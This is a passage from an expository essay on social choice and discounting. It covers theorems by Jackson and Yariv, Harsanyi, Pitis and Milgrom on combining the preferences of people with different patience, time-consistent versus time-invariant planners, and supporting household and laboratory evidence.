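The conflict requires at least three periods. Jackson and Yariv note that with two periods and people who differ only in patience, a planner can use the average discount factor without overriding a unanimous preference. The same is true over longer horizons if each stream contains only one dated reward. A designer who tests an averaging planner only on "this now or that later" questions would therefore miss the conflict.

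The theorem applies to each group separately, so the dictator may be Alice in one household and Bob in another. The result depends entirely on differences in patience. If everyone has the same discount factor but different tastes, the planner can average their utility functions and satisfy every condition. Such agreement on patience seems unlikely even within a marriage. Jackson and Yariv cite Martin Browning's analysis of Canadian data, which suggests that when a husband is 65, his wife can expect about 50% more remaining years of life than he can. This is a difference in survival odds rather than impatience, but the theorem still applies if the planner includes those odds in each person's discount factor.

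Suppose the planner can use a different discount factor for each period. Jackson and Yariv show that if everyone has the same utility function within a period, and its range is wide enough, the planner can respect unanimity only by using a weighted sum of individual utilities. If that sum gives positive weight to people with different discount factors, the planner is present-biased, meaning less patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones. In their example, a couple has discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Together they value 10 units today at 20 and 15 units tomorrow at 19.5, so they take the 10. When both rewards are delayed by a day, the values are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

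The couple's combined discount factor is 0.65 for the first day, 0.68 for the second and 0.72 for the third, and it approaches 0.8 as Constantine's share of the total shrinks. In a large population with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight on period t is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people who overvalue the present. A group can therefore look impulsive even though none of its members is. In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv found that almost nobody acting as a planner was time consistent.

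Majority voting fails in a different way. Jackson and Yariv consider three voters with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and three streams. The first stream gives the same amount in each of three periods. The second differs from the first by +1, −6 and +6, and the third differs from the first by +2, −6 and +3. The table shows how much each stream is worth to each voter, relative to the first.

| Voter's discount factor | First stream | Second stream | Third stream |
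|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The second stream beats the first by two votes to one, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. These voters care about how much they get immediately, how much they get overall, and how it is spread over time. Because their disagreement doesn't fall along a single line, the voter with the middle discount factor doesn't decide the outcome the way a median voter would. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles always exist when everyone has the same utility function within each period and no majority shares a discount factor.

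They also report that their theorem implies an analogue of Zuber's, because his setting includes streams that everyone shares, but that the reverse derivation does not work. However, they assume that individuals evaluate streams by adding over time, whereas Zuber derives this.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Jackson and Yariv's streams are certain, while a planner in a Markov decision process chooses under risk. Pitis's theorem covers that case, and it relies on a result that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, that the planner's do too, and that Pareto indifference holds. Then the planner's value for any prospect p is

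V_Σ(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + …

where V₁, V₂, … are the individuals' expected utilities, the weights w₁, w₂, … are fixed numbers, and c is a constant.

Pareto indifference means that if Alice and Bob are each indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner. The planner's value is therefore some function F of their two individual values. Suppose one prospect is worth 4 to Alice and 0 to Bob, and another is worth 0 to Alice and 4 to Bob. A fair coin toss between them is worth 2 to each, so the planner values it at F(2, 2). But the planner also maximises expected utility, so it values the toss at the average of F(4, 0) and F(0, 4). These must be equal, and the same argument works for every other pair of prospects and every other probability, so F must be linear.

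The weights can be negative, because Pareto indifference does not determine their signs. However, they are the same for every state and every policy, which is important to Pitis's proof.

Mongin and Pivato show that Harsanyi's theorem belongs to the same family as the argument about the grid. The rows again stand for people, but the columns now stand for possible states of the world rather than periods. Pareto makes the rows separable. The columns are separable if the planner never prefers a prospect that is worse in one state and the same in all others. Mongin and Pivato derive both the weighted sum and expected utility from these conditions and some further assumptions, including that the planner ranks outcomes the same way in every state. In their view, Harsanyi's case for adding therefore needs weaker premises than he thought, but a planner who rejects expected utility cannot accept all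 of those premises.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis asks whether a planner can meet four requirements at once:

- it satisfies the VNM axioms, as each individual does;
- it is time consistent, as each individual is;
- it satisfies Pareto indifference;
- it has a ranking for every possible set of individual preferences ("unrestricted domain"), and each person's preferences make some difference to that ranking ("sensitivity").

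He proves that no planner can, provided there are at least three policies and none of them is a lottery over the other two.

The proof compares two ways of continuing after the same action a in state s. Let D₁ be the advantage of the first continuation over the second for Alice, measured after a happens, and let D₂ be the same for Bob. The previous section derived the formula V = R + γV′ for anyone who satisfies the VNM axioms and time consistency. The reward for a is the same either way and cancels out, so before a happens, the first continuation's advantage is γ₁D₁ for Alice and γ₂D₂ for Bob.

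We can now calculate the planner's view of this advantage, before a happens, in two ways. If we apply Harsanyi's theorem first, it is

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

If we first apply the planner's own formula, with its discount factor γ_Σ, and then Harsanyi's theorem, it is

γ_Σ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

These must be equal, so

w₁(γ₁ − γ_Σ)D₁ + w₂(γ₂ − γ_Σ)D₂ = 0.

For a pair of continuations between which Alice is indifferent and Bob is not, D₁ is 0 and, by sensitivity, w₂ is not 0, so γ_Σ must equal γ₂. In the same way, a pair between which only Bob is indifferent gives γ_Σ = γ₁. Hence γ₁ = γ₂ = γ_Σ. This contradicts unrestricted domain, which allows Alice and Bob to have different discount factors.

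Pitis finds the two pairs using lotteries. Suppose Alice values three continuations, Π, Ω and Λ, at 1, −1 and 0, while Bob values them at −1, 3 and 0. A fair coin toss between Π and Ω is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob. A lottery that gives Π with probability 3/4 and Ω otherwise is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0 to Bob. Suppose also that Alice's discount factor is 0.5, Bob's is 0.9, and the planner gives each of them a weight of 1. The planner then values the coin toss at 0.9 more than Λ before a and 1 more afterwards, so the planner's factor has to be 0.9. The planner values the other lottery at 0.25 more than Λ before a and 0.5 more afterwards, so the factor has to be 0.5.

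Pitis lets the discount factors vary with the state and the action, so the theorem also covers the usual case of constant factors. If everyone's discount factors are equal, the contradiction in the proof does not arise and a Markovian combination exists. Pitis observes that reinforcement learning researchers who merged decision processes, or the value functions of different tasks, had assumed equal factors without justification.

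### Arrow's last theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow began his career with an impossibility theorem about collective choice. In the last week of his life, he described another, about environmental policy, which Milgrom (2024) completed in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*.

The agents share a Markov decision process, and each has its own discount factor. They may be families that care about their future members. A policy assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to each state. It is efficient if, from every starting state, no alternative is at least as good for all the agents and better for at least one. Milgrom proves that if all the discount factors differ and every state can follow every other, any efficient policy is a single agent's favourite in every state.

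The proof follows the agents' weights over time. An efficient policy must maximise some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. After one period, the plan that was best at the outset gives Alice 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, of Bob's weight. But the household may now be back in its original state, where a policy that depends only on the state must do the same as before. The policy must therefore be optimal for both the old and new weights. The same argument applies after ten periods, when Alice's relative weight is under 0.003. In the limit her weight is zero, so the policy must be optimal for Bob alone. In general, the dictator is the most patient agent who has any weight at the start.

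Milgrom's theorem holds if an efficient policy must also be unbeaten by plans that change course after the first period. He defines policies as rules that depend only on the state, but his proof compares them with such plans. In the work-and-play example, tossing a fair coin every day scores 0.5 on the play objective and 1.5 on the work objective. No rule that depends only on the state, and no lottery over such rules, scores higher on one objective without scoring lower on the other. The coin toss would therefore count as efficient if it were compared only with these, although it is not the best policy for either objective. But playing once and then working forever beats it, scoring 0.5 on the play objective and 2.7 on the work objective.

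In Milgrom's theorem, the policy cannot take account of the date, and the theorem does not mention time consistency. If some transitions between states were impossible, the states could form a sequence that never repeats, and an efficient policy could favour Alice early on and Bob later. Milgrom excludes this partly because Arrow held that the date should be irrelevant when evaluating environmental policy that begins today. One could accept Arrow's view and still think that a promise made to Alice last year should matter.

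As in Jackson and Yariv's theorem, the dictator may depend on the agents' preferences, whereas in Arrow's theorem the same agent is dictator for all preferences. Several agents with the same discount factor can jointly be the dictator, in which case the policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities.

### How the assumptions differ

| Theorem | What is ranked | Is there risk? | Main conditions | Result |
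|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The aggregation of preferences* | Grids with a separate stream for each person | Covers both cases | Pareto, history independence, time consistency | Individuals and planner must add; with stationarity, everyone must also share one constant rate |
| Jackson and Yariv | One stream that everyone shares | No | Unanimity, stationarity, independence of periods that agree | With different discount factors, one person dictates |
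| Pitis | Policies from any starting state, and lotteries over them | Yes | VNM axioms, time consistency, Pareto indifference, unrestricted domain, sensitivity | No ranking meets all the conditions |
| Milgrom | Policies that depend only on the current state | Yes | Efficiency in every state, every state can follow every other | With different discount factors, one agent dictates |

The theorems do not all use the same Pareto condition, and some responses weaken it. Pitis's theorem requires only Pareto indifference, but it makes two assumptions that the others do not.

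The first assumption is unrestricted domain. Pitis requires a planner that could handle every possible group, while Jackson and Yariv's theorem applies to any given group whose members differ in patience. Dropping the assumption because a system will serve only one household does not help much, since the algebra uses very little of it. A particular Alice and Bob produce the same contradiction if their discount factors differ and, after some action, each is indifferent between two continuations of which the other prefers one.

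The second assumption, about starting states, matters much more. The proof uses the same weights before and after the action, which Harsanyi's theorem guarantees only if the planner can compare prospects that start in s with prospects that start in s′. But an agent in s can never choose to already be in s′. To make sense of the comparison, Pitis imagines an earlier position, behind a "veil of ignorance", from which the agent chooses between lotteries over starting states. He also assumes history independence, which is not one of his four requirements.

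Without that assumption, Harsanyi's theorem gives a separate set of weights for each history, and the two expressions for the planner's view no longer conflict. Millner and Heal reach a similar conclusion for streams without risk. A planner that serves people with different discount factors cannot be stationary unless it follows only one person's preferences, but it can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance.

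## The case for weights that depend on the past

The planner in the work-and-play example abandoned its plan because it gave both objectives equal weight on the first day and again on the second. One response is to keep the Pareto condition and time consistency but let the weights change over time.

### Which weights keep the plan

Millner and Heal consider a planner that values a stream by a weighted sum of everyone's discounted sums, and they let the weights depend on the history in any way. Only one pattern of weights is time consistent.

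Suppose the weights are w_A and w_B today, and w′_A and w′_B once an outcome a has happened. Alice values the stream (a, c) at u_A(a) + γ_A V_A(c), and Bob values it in the same way with his own utility and discount factor. When the planner compares (a, c) with (a, c′) today, the terms for a cancel, so the continuation c counts as

w_A γ_A V_A(c) + w_B γ_B V_B(c).

After a has happened, the same continuation counts as

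w′_A V_A(c) + w′_B V_B(c).

These formulas rank every pair of continuations in the same order only if w′_A and w′_B stand in the same proportion as w_A γ_A and w_B γ_B. So each person's weight must shrink by that person's own discount factor. After t periods, if we rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, person i has the weight

w_i(t) = w_i(0) γ_i^t / Σ_j w_j(0) γ_j^t.

For example, suppose Alice has a discount factor of 0.5, Bob has one of 0.9, and both have a weight of 1. The planner must choose between 10 units of welfare for Alice tomorrow and 6 for Bob tomorrow. Today it values these at 5 and 5.4, so it promises the 6 units to Bob. If the weights are still equal tomorrow, it will value the options at 10 and 6 and break the promise. If the weights change to 0.5 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob, it will value them at 5 and 5.4 again and keep the promise.

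Millner and Heal also prove that the planner is time invariant only if its weights stay constant. A planner that gives positive weight to people with different discount factors therefore has to choose between time consistency and time invariance. But it doesn't need a dictator. The planner that used a compromise factor of 0.7 refused a three-period change worth 3 each to Alice and Bob. A planner that starts with equal weights on their discounted sums accepts the change, because 3 + 3 is positive.

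### The same rule under risk

Pitis works out which history-dependent weights escape his impossibility theorem. As before, let D₁ and D₂ be the advantages of one continuation over another for Alice and Bob, measured after an action a. The planner's view of the difference before a must match its view afterwards, multiplied by its own discount factor γ_Σ:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_Σ(w′₁D₁ + w′₂D₂).

With w₁ and w₂ on both sides, this equation forced everyone to have the same factor. With new weights on the right, it holds for all values of D₁ and D₂ as long as each new weight is w_iγ_i/γ_Σ. Since γ_Σ is the same for everybody, it has no effect on the proportions, and we can write the rule as

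w_i(next) = w_i × γ_i.

Pitis proves that, for any initial weights, a planner using this rule satisfies all his axioms after every history. The algebra is the same as in Millner and Heal's riskless setting because, in both, the two options share a first step, which cancels.

We can now finish the work-and-play example. After one step the weight is 0.5 for the play objective and 0.9 for the work objective.

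| Plan from the second day | Play objective, weighted | Work objective, weighted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work forever | 0 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Play once more, then work forever | 0.25 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Play forever | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Working from now on is best, so the planner keeps its original plan. Each sum is the value the planner gave the whole plan on the first day (3.20, 3.18 and 1.00) minus the 0.50 it has already collected by playing.

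### The planner's own discount factor

The rule fixes the proportions between the weights but not their overall size, so it leaves γ_Σ undetermined. Pitis mentions several ways to choose it. In his example he sets the factor to 1. One could also use the highest individual factor, or whatever factor makes the weights sum to 1 at every step.

| Choice of factor | Factor for the first step | Next weight on play | Next weight on work |
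|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Highest individual factor | 0.9 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Weights sum to 1, starting from ½ each | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, reaches the last option by a different method. In his model, people with different discount factors pool their capital and decide each period how much to consume and invest. He looks for the Pareto-optimal plans, letting the weights vary without imposing a formula on them. The weights then follow Millner and Heal's rule, and the group's discount factor is the weighted average of its members' factors. In the work-and-play example, this average is 0.7 for the first step and 0.76 for the second, and rises towards 0.9.

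All three choices keep the weights in the ratio 5 to 9, so they lead to the same actions. The choice matters when someone compares the planner's value across different starting points or mixes its updated weights with fresh ones, because the result then depends on the size of the updated weights. Pitis regards the choice as a normative question and leaves it open, but he warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

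### A clock is often enough

Pitis introduces the remedy as a way to track past play, so that the planner does not reward itself for playing again. But with constant discount factors, the planner only has to know what day it is, because the weights after one step are 0.5 and 0.9 whatever it did on the first day. If it worked that day by mistake and missed its turn to play, it should still work on the second day, when playing would add 0.25 and working 0.27.

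"Weights that depend on the past" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the simplest version of this view, because the history-independent planner that weighted Alice's welfare in period t by 0.5^t and Bob's by 0.9^t already followed the rule.

If the discount factors vary, the planner must track more than elapsed time. Suppose Alice's factor is 0.8 in a year when she is in debt and 0.9 in any other year. After ten years, the rule multiplies her initial weight by 0.35 if she was never in debt, and by 0.24 if she was in debt for three of those years. The planner can keep a running product of each person's factors, which requires little memory.

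The planner also needs more information when people's preferences are not additive. Alice, for example, judged her life by its worst period, so the planner needs a record of her lowest welfare so far, which no sequence of weights fixed in advance can replace.

### Ada and Bertha

The argument so far shows only that a consistent planner is possible. Millner and Heal also argue that people would want one. In their example, identical twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A time-consistent planner who believes in equal shares gives each of them half and never needs to revisit the split.

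A time-invariant planner starts the same way but comes back ten years later. By then Ada has spent much of her money and Bertha has saved much of hers. The planner reasons that the past is over and that the twins' circumstances are otherwise the same as before, so she takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair to Bertha.

Suppose that Ada has a discount factor of 0.9 a year and Bertha 0.95, that savings earn no interest, and that each twin's utility is the logarithm of her spending. If we ignore mortality, Ada's best plan is to spend a tenth of what she has left each year, and Bertha's is to spend a twentieth. After ten years, Ada has 35% of her half left and Bertha has 60% of hers. To even these out, the time-invariant planner must take about a fifth of Bertha's remaining savings and give it to Ada. A planner that ran both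 accounts with Millner and Heal's weights would move no money between them.

However, it would do so only if Ada's initial weight were twice Bertha's. Dividing the money equally requires unequal weights because an impatient person wants to spend more of her share early. With equal weights, the planner would treat the twins alike in the first year and favour Bertha in every later one, and Ada would get only a third of the fortune. The theorems allow any initial weights, so the designer has to choose them, and setting them equal because that seems neutral would favour Bertha.

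Millner and Heal offer an interpretation in which nobody's weight changes. Suppose that Ada's welfare at seventy is not just the value of the years to come, but her lifetime utility counted from sixty:

(utility from the past ten years, discounted to age sixty) + 0.9¹⁰ × (value of the future).

A planner that puts a constant weight on this quantity cannot change the first part, so it will act as if it gave Ada's future 0.9¹⁰ times its original weight. On this reading, the planner gives Ada's life as much weight as ever, but her remaining years make up a smaller part of it.

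We cannot infer from Ada's choices whether this is the right measure of her welfare. She would make the same choices if she cared only about the future, because she cannot change the past. Millner and Heal acknowledge this. The case for shrinking weights is therefore an ethical one. One reason they give is that people may get "memory utility" from past consumption. Another is that a particular date, such as the day of the bequest, may matter morally even if people look only forward.

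I find it hard to get the full intuition about the twins out of the formula, 

a sceptic might say, because the formula responds only to the date. The sceptic would have a point. Suppose that a bank error had kept Ada from spending anything for the whole decade. Her weight at seventy would be the same as if she had spent ten years enjoying herself, and a planner that divided the remaining money by those weights would give her 37% of it. Most people who side with Bertha do so because Ada has already had her fun, and the formula takes no account of whether she has.

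### Hayashi's consistent updating

*Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (Hayashi, 2011) describes a planner that takes the past into account. It begins with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Each has two units of food in summer. The ant saves one and the grasshopper eats both, so one unit is left in winter. In an old version of the fable the ant keeps it, while in Disney's the ants take the grasshopper in.

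A time-consistent planner that splits the unit equally in winter must have judged in summer that the ant should get 1 and then 0.5, while the grasshopper gets 2 and then 0.5. That plan was never fair, even though the equal split looks fair in winter. Letting the ant keep everything avoids this problem, but Hayashi finds this hard to justify without mentioning the summer. He concludes that ignoring the past may be sensible for an individual but is not an appealing principle for a group.

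He is just as dissatisfied with a planner that follows the old plan only because it is the old plan, which he calls being a "slave" of the past. He thinks the winter decision needs an ethical reason that holds in winter. He therefore requires the principles behind the summer ranking to hold for the winter ranking in its own right, although the weights may change. Some principles pass this test, including the Pareto condition and aversion to inequality. Anonymity, the principle that swapping people's names makes no difference, can fail it because in winter the people named have different pasts.

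With a few further axioms, only two kinds of planner remain. One adds up discounted sums, and its weights follow the rule w_i(0)γ_i^t. The other cares about equality between lives, and it maximises

−Σ a_i e^(−λ_i U_i)

where U_i is person i's lifetime discounted utility, a_i is an initial weight, and λ_i measures how strongly the planner dislikes inequality. If we split U_i into a past part and a future part, the exponential splits into a product, and the past part becomes a factor of e^(−λ_i × past utility) in the person's weight. The more someone has already enjoyed, the less weight that person has now.

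Suppose that in the fable each unit of food is worth one unit of welfare, there is no discounting, the initial weights are equal, and both λs are 1. The winter weights are then in the ratio e^(−1) to e^(−2), or 73% for the ant and 27% for the grasshopper. The planner gives the ant the whole unit, which brings both lifetime totals to 2. This planner would also treat Ada differently depending on whether she had spent her money or the bank had frozen it. To set its weights, it must keep a record of past welfare as well as track time.

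Millner and Heal limit their ethical claim to a fixed group that is present throughout, like the twins. They think time invariance may describe decisions better when different people take over the decisions in each generation.

### Evidence from Spanish households

Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in *Consume now or later?*, used a Spanish survey from 1985 to 1997 to study the spending of 2,083 married couples, each followed for four consecutive quarters. Without assuming a particular form of utility function, they checked whether any utility functions and discount factors could make each couple's purchases of eight kinds of goods the best plan it could afford.

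They first tested a model in which each couple had a single discount factor and an unchanging household utility function. They then tested one in which the spouses could have different factors, with a fixed weight on each spouse's discounted sum from the first quarter onwards. They also ran both tests on random spending to see how demanding each was.

| Model | Couples that fit | Random spending that fits | Difference |
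|---|---|---|---|
| One discount factor per couple | 14% | 15% | −0.01 |
| One discount factor per spouse | 97% | 41% | 0.57 |

The first model does no better than chance. It does somewhat better for 189 people living alone, with a difference of 0.14, which suggests that its poor performance for couples comes partly from combining two people. A third model, in which the spouses share a discount factor but can renegotiate their weights, had much weaker support than the second.

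Adams and colleagues present the result as an explanation of why households are time inconsistent. Millner and Heal draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The second model puts a fixed weight on each spouse's discounted sum from the first quarter. This is the lifetime-utility version of Millner and Heal's rule, so the couples that fit the model behave like time-consistent planners. The disagreement is over the definition of time consistency, which for Adams and colleagues requires both stationarity and time invariance.

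Millner and Heal make a similar complaint about Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiment. Its subjects chose, for instance, between 105 units now and 160 a period later, and then between the same amounts, both delayed by one period. Nearly all violated stationarity. But nobody received a first-period outcome and then chose again, so the experiment could not show whether subjects would have kept to a plan.

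The household data fit the theory well, but they are not strong evidence that couples keep to such weights for long. The data cover each couple for only a year, and the weights hardly change in that time. If one spouse discounts at 1% a year and the other at 3%, equal weights become 50.5% and 49.5% after a year. The model also assumes that couples foresee prices perfectly and can borrow and save freely, and two fifths of randomly generated spending patterns pass the same test.

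### How far the weights drift

Over longer periods, the same two rates produce very different weights. With continuous discounting and equal initial weights, the impatient person's share after t years is 1/(1 + e^(0.02t)). The group's discount rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each person's share.

| Years | Impatient person's share | Group's discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00% |
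| 45 | 29% | 1.58% |
| 100 | 12% | 1.24% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 1.04% |
| 500 | 0.005% | 1.00% |

The planner would have to start with a weight on the impatient person about 22,000 times the other person's to give her an equal say in year 500. Alcalá shows that, similarly, in any group with one most patient member, everyone else's weight tends to zero but never reaches it in finite time. Milgrom's proof relies on the same drift, but a planner with a clock can at least give the others the weight they are due in the early years.

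The drift is easier to defend when it comes from impatience than when it comes from risk. Suppose Alice has a lower discount factor than Bob only because she is more likely to die young. A plan made today for the case where both are alive in thirty years should give her the weight she started with. The probability that both survive multiplies her welfare and Bob's equally, so it does not change their relative weights. A planner that shrank her weight would penalise her for a death that did not happen. The planner should include the risk of death in its probabilities and apply the rule only to any remaining impatience.

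The starting date matters too. If the household replaces its planning system after forty-five years and the new one begins with equal weights, the impatient person's share rises from 29% back to 50%, and the new system may drop plans that the old one made for the patient person. To stay consistent, the new system must start with the weights the old one had reached, so a choice made on the first day still governs people who may no longer agree with it.

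## The case for deciding afresh in each period

A replacement system that starts again with equal weights will break some of its predecessor's promises, but it is arguably the fairer of the two. After forty-five years, the household includes people who were children, or not yet born, when the original weights were chosen. It is not obvious why a planner should give the impatient among them less weight just because the date is later. On this view, a planner should apply the same weights at every date and accept that it will sometimes revise its plans, which in Millner and Heal's terms means keeping time invariance and giving up time consistency.

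### Control by the first period

The best argument for this view is that a time-consistent planner always follows the ranking it had on the first day. If people's preferences later change in a way that this ranking did not allow for, the change has no effect. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and says it is, in a sense, the definition of time consistency. Although he worked out which weights keep a plan consistent, he argues against letting consistency determine policy over a long horizon, because "our current generation should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors".

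A formal version of the argument goes back to a 1978 theorem by John Ferejohn and Talbot Page, which Bossert and Suzumura (2010) restate and extend in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*. The theorem assumes an infinite sequence of generations, one for each period, and each generation ranks whole streams. The planner has to combine these rankings into one, and it knows only the rankings, not how strongly each generation holds its preferences. Ferejohn and Page started from Arrow's conditions for collective choice, which require the planner's rule to work for every possible set of rankings, follow unanimous strict preferences, and compare any two streams using only the generations' rankings of those two.

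These conditions imply a dictator when the number of people is finite, but not when it is infinite, so Ferejohn and Page added stationarity. This condition says that if two streams begin with the same outcome, removing it must not change their order. They proved that any rule satisfying all the conditions makes the first generation a dictator. The dictator can't be a later generation because stationarity only covers removing outcomes from the start of a stream, so period 1 is always removed before period 5.

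Ferejohn and Page did not establish whether any such rule exists. Edward Packel proved in 1980 that none does, and Bossert and Suzumura reached the same result from weaker assumptions. They let the planner's ranking be incomplete or even cyclic, and they assume that no generation cares about the past. They prove the result with a single example, in which each generation builds a park or a library. Odd-numbered generations want a park in their own period, and even-numbered ones want a library. Generation 1 also cares about generation 3, and if two streams give generation 1 the same building, it prefers the one with a park in period 3.

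| Stream | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | library | park | library | park | library |
| B | park | library | park | library | park |
| C | library | library | park | library | park |

In A nobody gets the building they want, in B everybody does, and in C everybody does except generation 1. Every generation prefers C to A, including generation 1, which gets a library either way but likes the park that C provides in period 3. The planner must therefore prefer C to A. A and C both begin with a library. Dropping that first period turns C into A and A into B, so stationarity requires the planner to prefer A to B, although every generation prefers B.

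Bossert and Suzumura think the problem is this form of stationarity, which still counts generation 1's preferences after its period has passed. They propose removing the generation along with its outcome. If each generation cares only about its own period, a planner can satisfy the new condition and some standard ones only through what they call a chronological dictatorship. Generation 1 decides first, and each later generation settles only what all earlier generations are indifferent about.

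However, this result depends on the planner having only rankings to work with. A planner that could compare strengths of preference might add up the generations' welfare with a discount factor of 0.99. If we then remove the first period and its generation, the remaining weights keep their proportions, so the order of the remaining streams stays the same. No generation is a dictator under this rule.

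Pitis also considers a planner of this kind. He treats each time step as a generation with its own view of the whole future, and combines these views once and for all, giving each a positive weight. With infinitely many generations, the weights must eventually become tiny for the sum to stay finite. So whenever the planner prefers one plan to another, some finite number of early generations is enough to determine that preference, whatever the later ones want. With weights of 0.99^t, the first 69 generations hold just over half the total. Pitis calls this a finite-prefix dictatorship and thinks it is little better than control by the first period.

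"Dictatorship" seems a harsh word for this. The first 69 generations can outvote all the others only if they are nearly unanimous and feel strongly, and with a discount factor of 0.999 it would take the first 693. A planner that decides afresh with the same discounted weights also favours the generations nearest to it, but the favoured group moves forward with the planner, so every generation belongs to it at some point.

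### The descendants of the impatient

Under time-consistent weights, the most patient person's share of the total approaches 100%. Something similar happens to wealth without a planner. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if people differ in patience, the most patient will eventually own everything and the rest will live at subsistence level. Robert Becker and Truman Bewley proved versions of this in the early 1980s.

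The twins Ada and Bertha each inherit half of an estate. Each year, Ada spends a tenth of what she has left and Bertha spends a twentieth. If savings earn about 5.3% interest, Bertha's half stays the same size forever, while Ada's shrinks to 7% of its original size after fifty years and to less than half a percent after a hundred.

Someone who inherits at sixty will not live another hundred years, so the example works better with two families who keep these habits. Most people sided with Bertha because Ada had already had her fun, but Ada's great-grandchildren have had none. A planner that still gives them a tiny weight because of Ada's impatience penalizes them for something they did not do.

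Millner and Heal similarly distinguish between a fixed group and a succession of different people. In their example, a nation discovers an oil deposit large enough to pay for public goods for generations. Some citizens are Avaricious and favour a high discount rate between generations, while others are Benevolent and favour a low one. In each period, the citizens alive at the time decide how much oil to extract.

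A planner could add up the lifetime welfare of everyone who will ever live in the country, with a weight for each person, and ignore citizens' opinions about how much the future matters. This planner would be time consistent, but Millner and Heal doubt that any nation would decide this way. They expect each generation to compromise between the opinions of its own members. If the mix of Avaricious and Benevolent citizens stays stable, the compromise gives their opinions the same weights in every period.

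They say this describes what nations are likely to do and has no bearing on what nations ought to do. Anyone defending fresh weights must therefore add a moral premise, such as that no generation's opinions about the future have more authority than another's. That premise is plausible, but it gives later generations only limited protection, because a greedy generation may use most of the oil before the next one gets to decide.

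### Discount rates that fall with distance

Suppose half the citizens discount the future at 1% a year and half at 3%, and the planner weights the two groups equally. The planner then multiplies welfare t years ahead by the average of e^(−0.01t) and e^(−0.03t). The table shows this average, the constant rate that would give the same multiplier over that delay, and the multiplier that a planner with a constant rate of 2% would use.

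| Years ahead | Average of the two factors | Equivalent constant rate | Factor at a constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 2.00% | 0.980 |
| 50 | 0.415 | 1.76% | 0.368 |
| 100 | 0.209 | 1.57% | 0.135 |
| 200 | 0.069 | 1.34% | 0.018 |
| 500 | 0.0034 | 1.14% | 0.00005 |

The equivalent rate falls because the 3% citizens soon contribute almost nothing to the average. After 500 years it is close to the lower rate, and the planner gives welfare that far away about 74 times the weight it would have at 2%. This is the present bias that Jackson and Yariv derived for groups whose members differ in patience. Martin Weitzman and other economists proposed falling rates for very long-lived public projects. According to Jackson and Yariv, Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser found that a group with enough uncertainty and variety behaves like one person whose discount factor changes over time.

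A planner that recalculates this average in every period will reverse some of its earlier choices. Suppose extracting an oil reserve would add 1 unit of welfare in year 100 or 4 units in year 200. Viewed from today, extracting in year 100 is worth 0.209 and waiting is worth 4 × 0.069 = 0.276, so today's citizens plan to wait. In year 100, extracting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 4 × 0.209 = 0.84, so the citizens living then extract the oil. Today's plan gave the patient citizens of year 100 about 88% of the weight, and the new decision gives them 50%.

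The reversal comes from resetting the weights, not from the falling rate itself. Suppose everyone is equally patient, but the planner does not know whether the yearly risk of a disaster that ends everything is 1% or 3%, and thinks both equally likely. Its factors are the same as those in the table. But after a century without disaster, the probability of the lower risk has risen from 50% to 88%, so the planner in year 100 still agrees with the plan it made at the start. A designer who gives a planner a falling rate because of uncertainty about risk should therefore let it update these probabilities as it survives, instead of restarting the schedule every year.

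Repeated reversals can leave a planner much worse off. The planner in the work-and-play example puts off work every day, yet by the standards it holds at every date, it would do better if it had never been free to revise the plan. Foreseeing the later delays does not help, because playing today adds more to the total than working does, whatever the planner expects to do later. It therefore plays unless today's choice would change later ones.

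### How groups choose in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv tested how people choose when they plan for others. Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. The subjects' own earnings depended on somebody else's choices, so they had no selfish reason to prefer either option. Jackson and Yariv's 2011 working paper gives the details.

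Jackson and Yariv assigned each group member a discount factor and showed the subjects what each delayed reward was worth to that member, in experimental cents, so nobody had to wait for the money. They did this to control how patient the members were, because a student's real patience is hard to measure. In one pair of choices, the first member had a factor of 0.2 and the second a factor of 0.9, while the third received 80 cents whatever was chosen.

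| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of subjects took the 105 in the first choice and the 160 in the second, where both rewards arrive a period later. Across all such pairs of choices, 75% of subjects were present-biased, and only one of the sixty was what Jackson and Yariv call time consistent. The others were biased towards the future or followed no single pattern. If subjects had answered at random, the probability of so many being present-biased would be around 10⁻²⁸.

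Someone who only adds up the payoffs will switch in this way, and just under a third of subjects behaved as if they were doing that. The rest also seemed to dislike unequal payoffs, though most gave inequality only a little weight.

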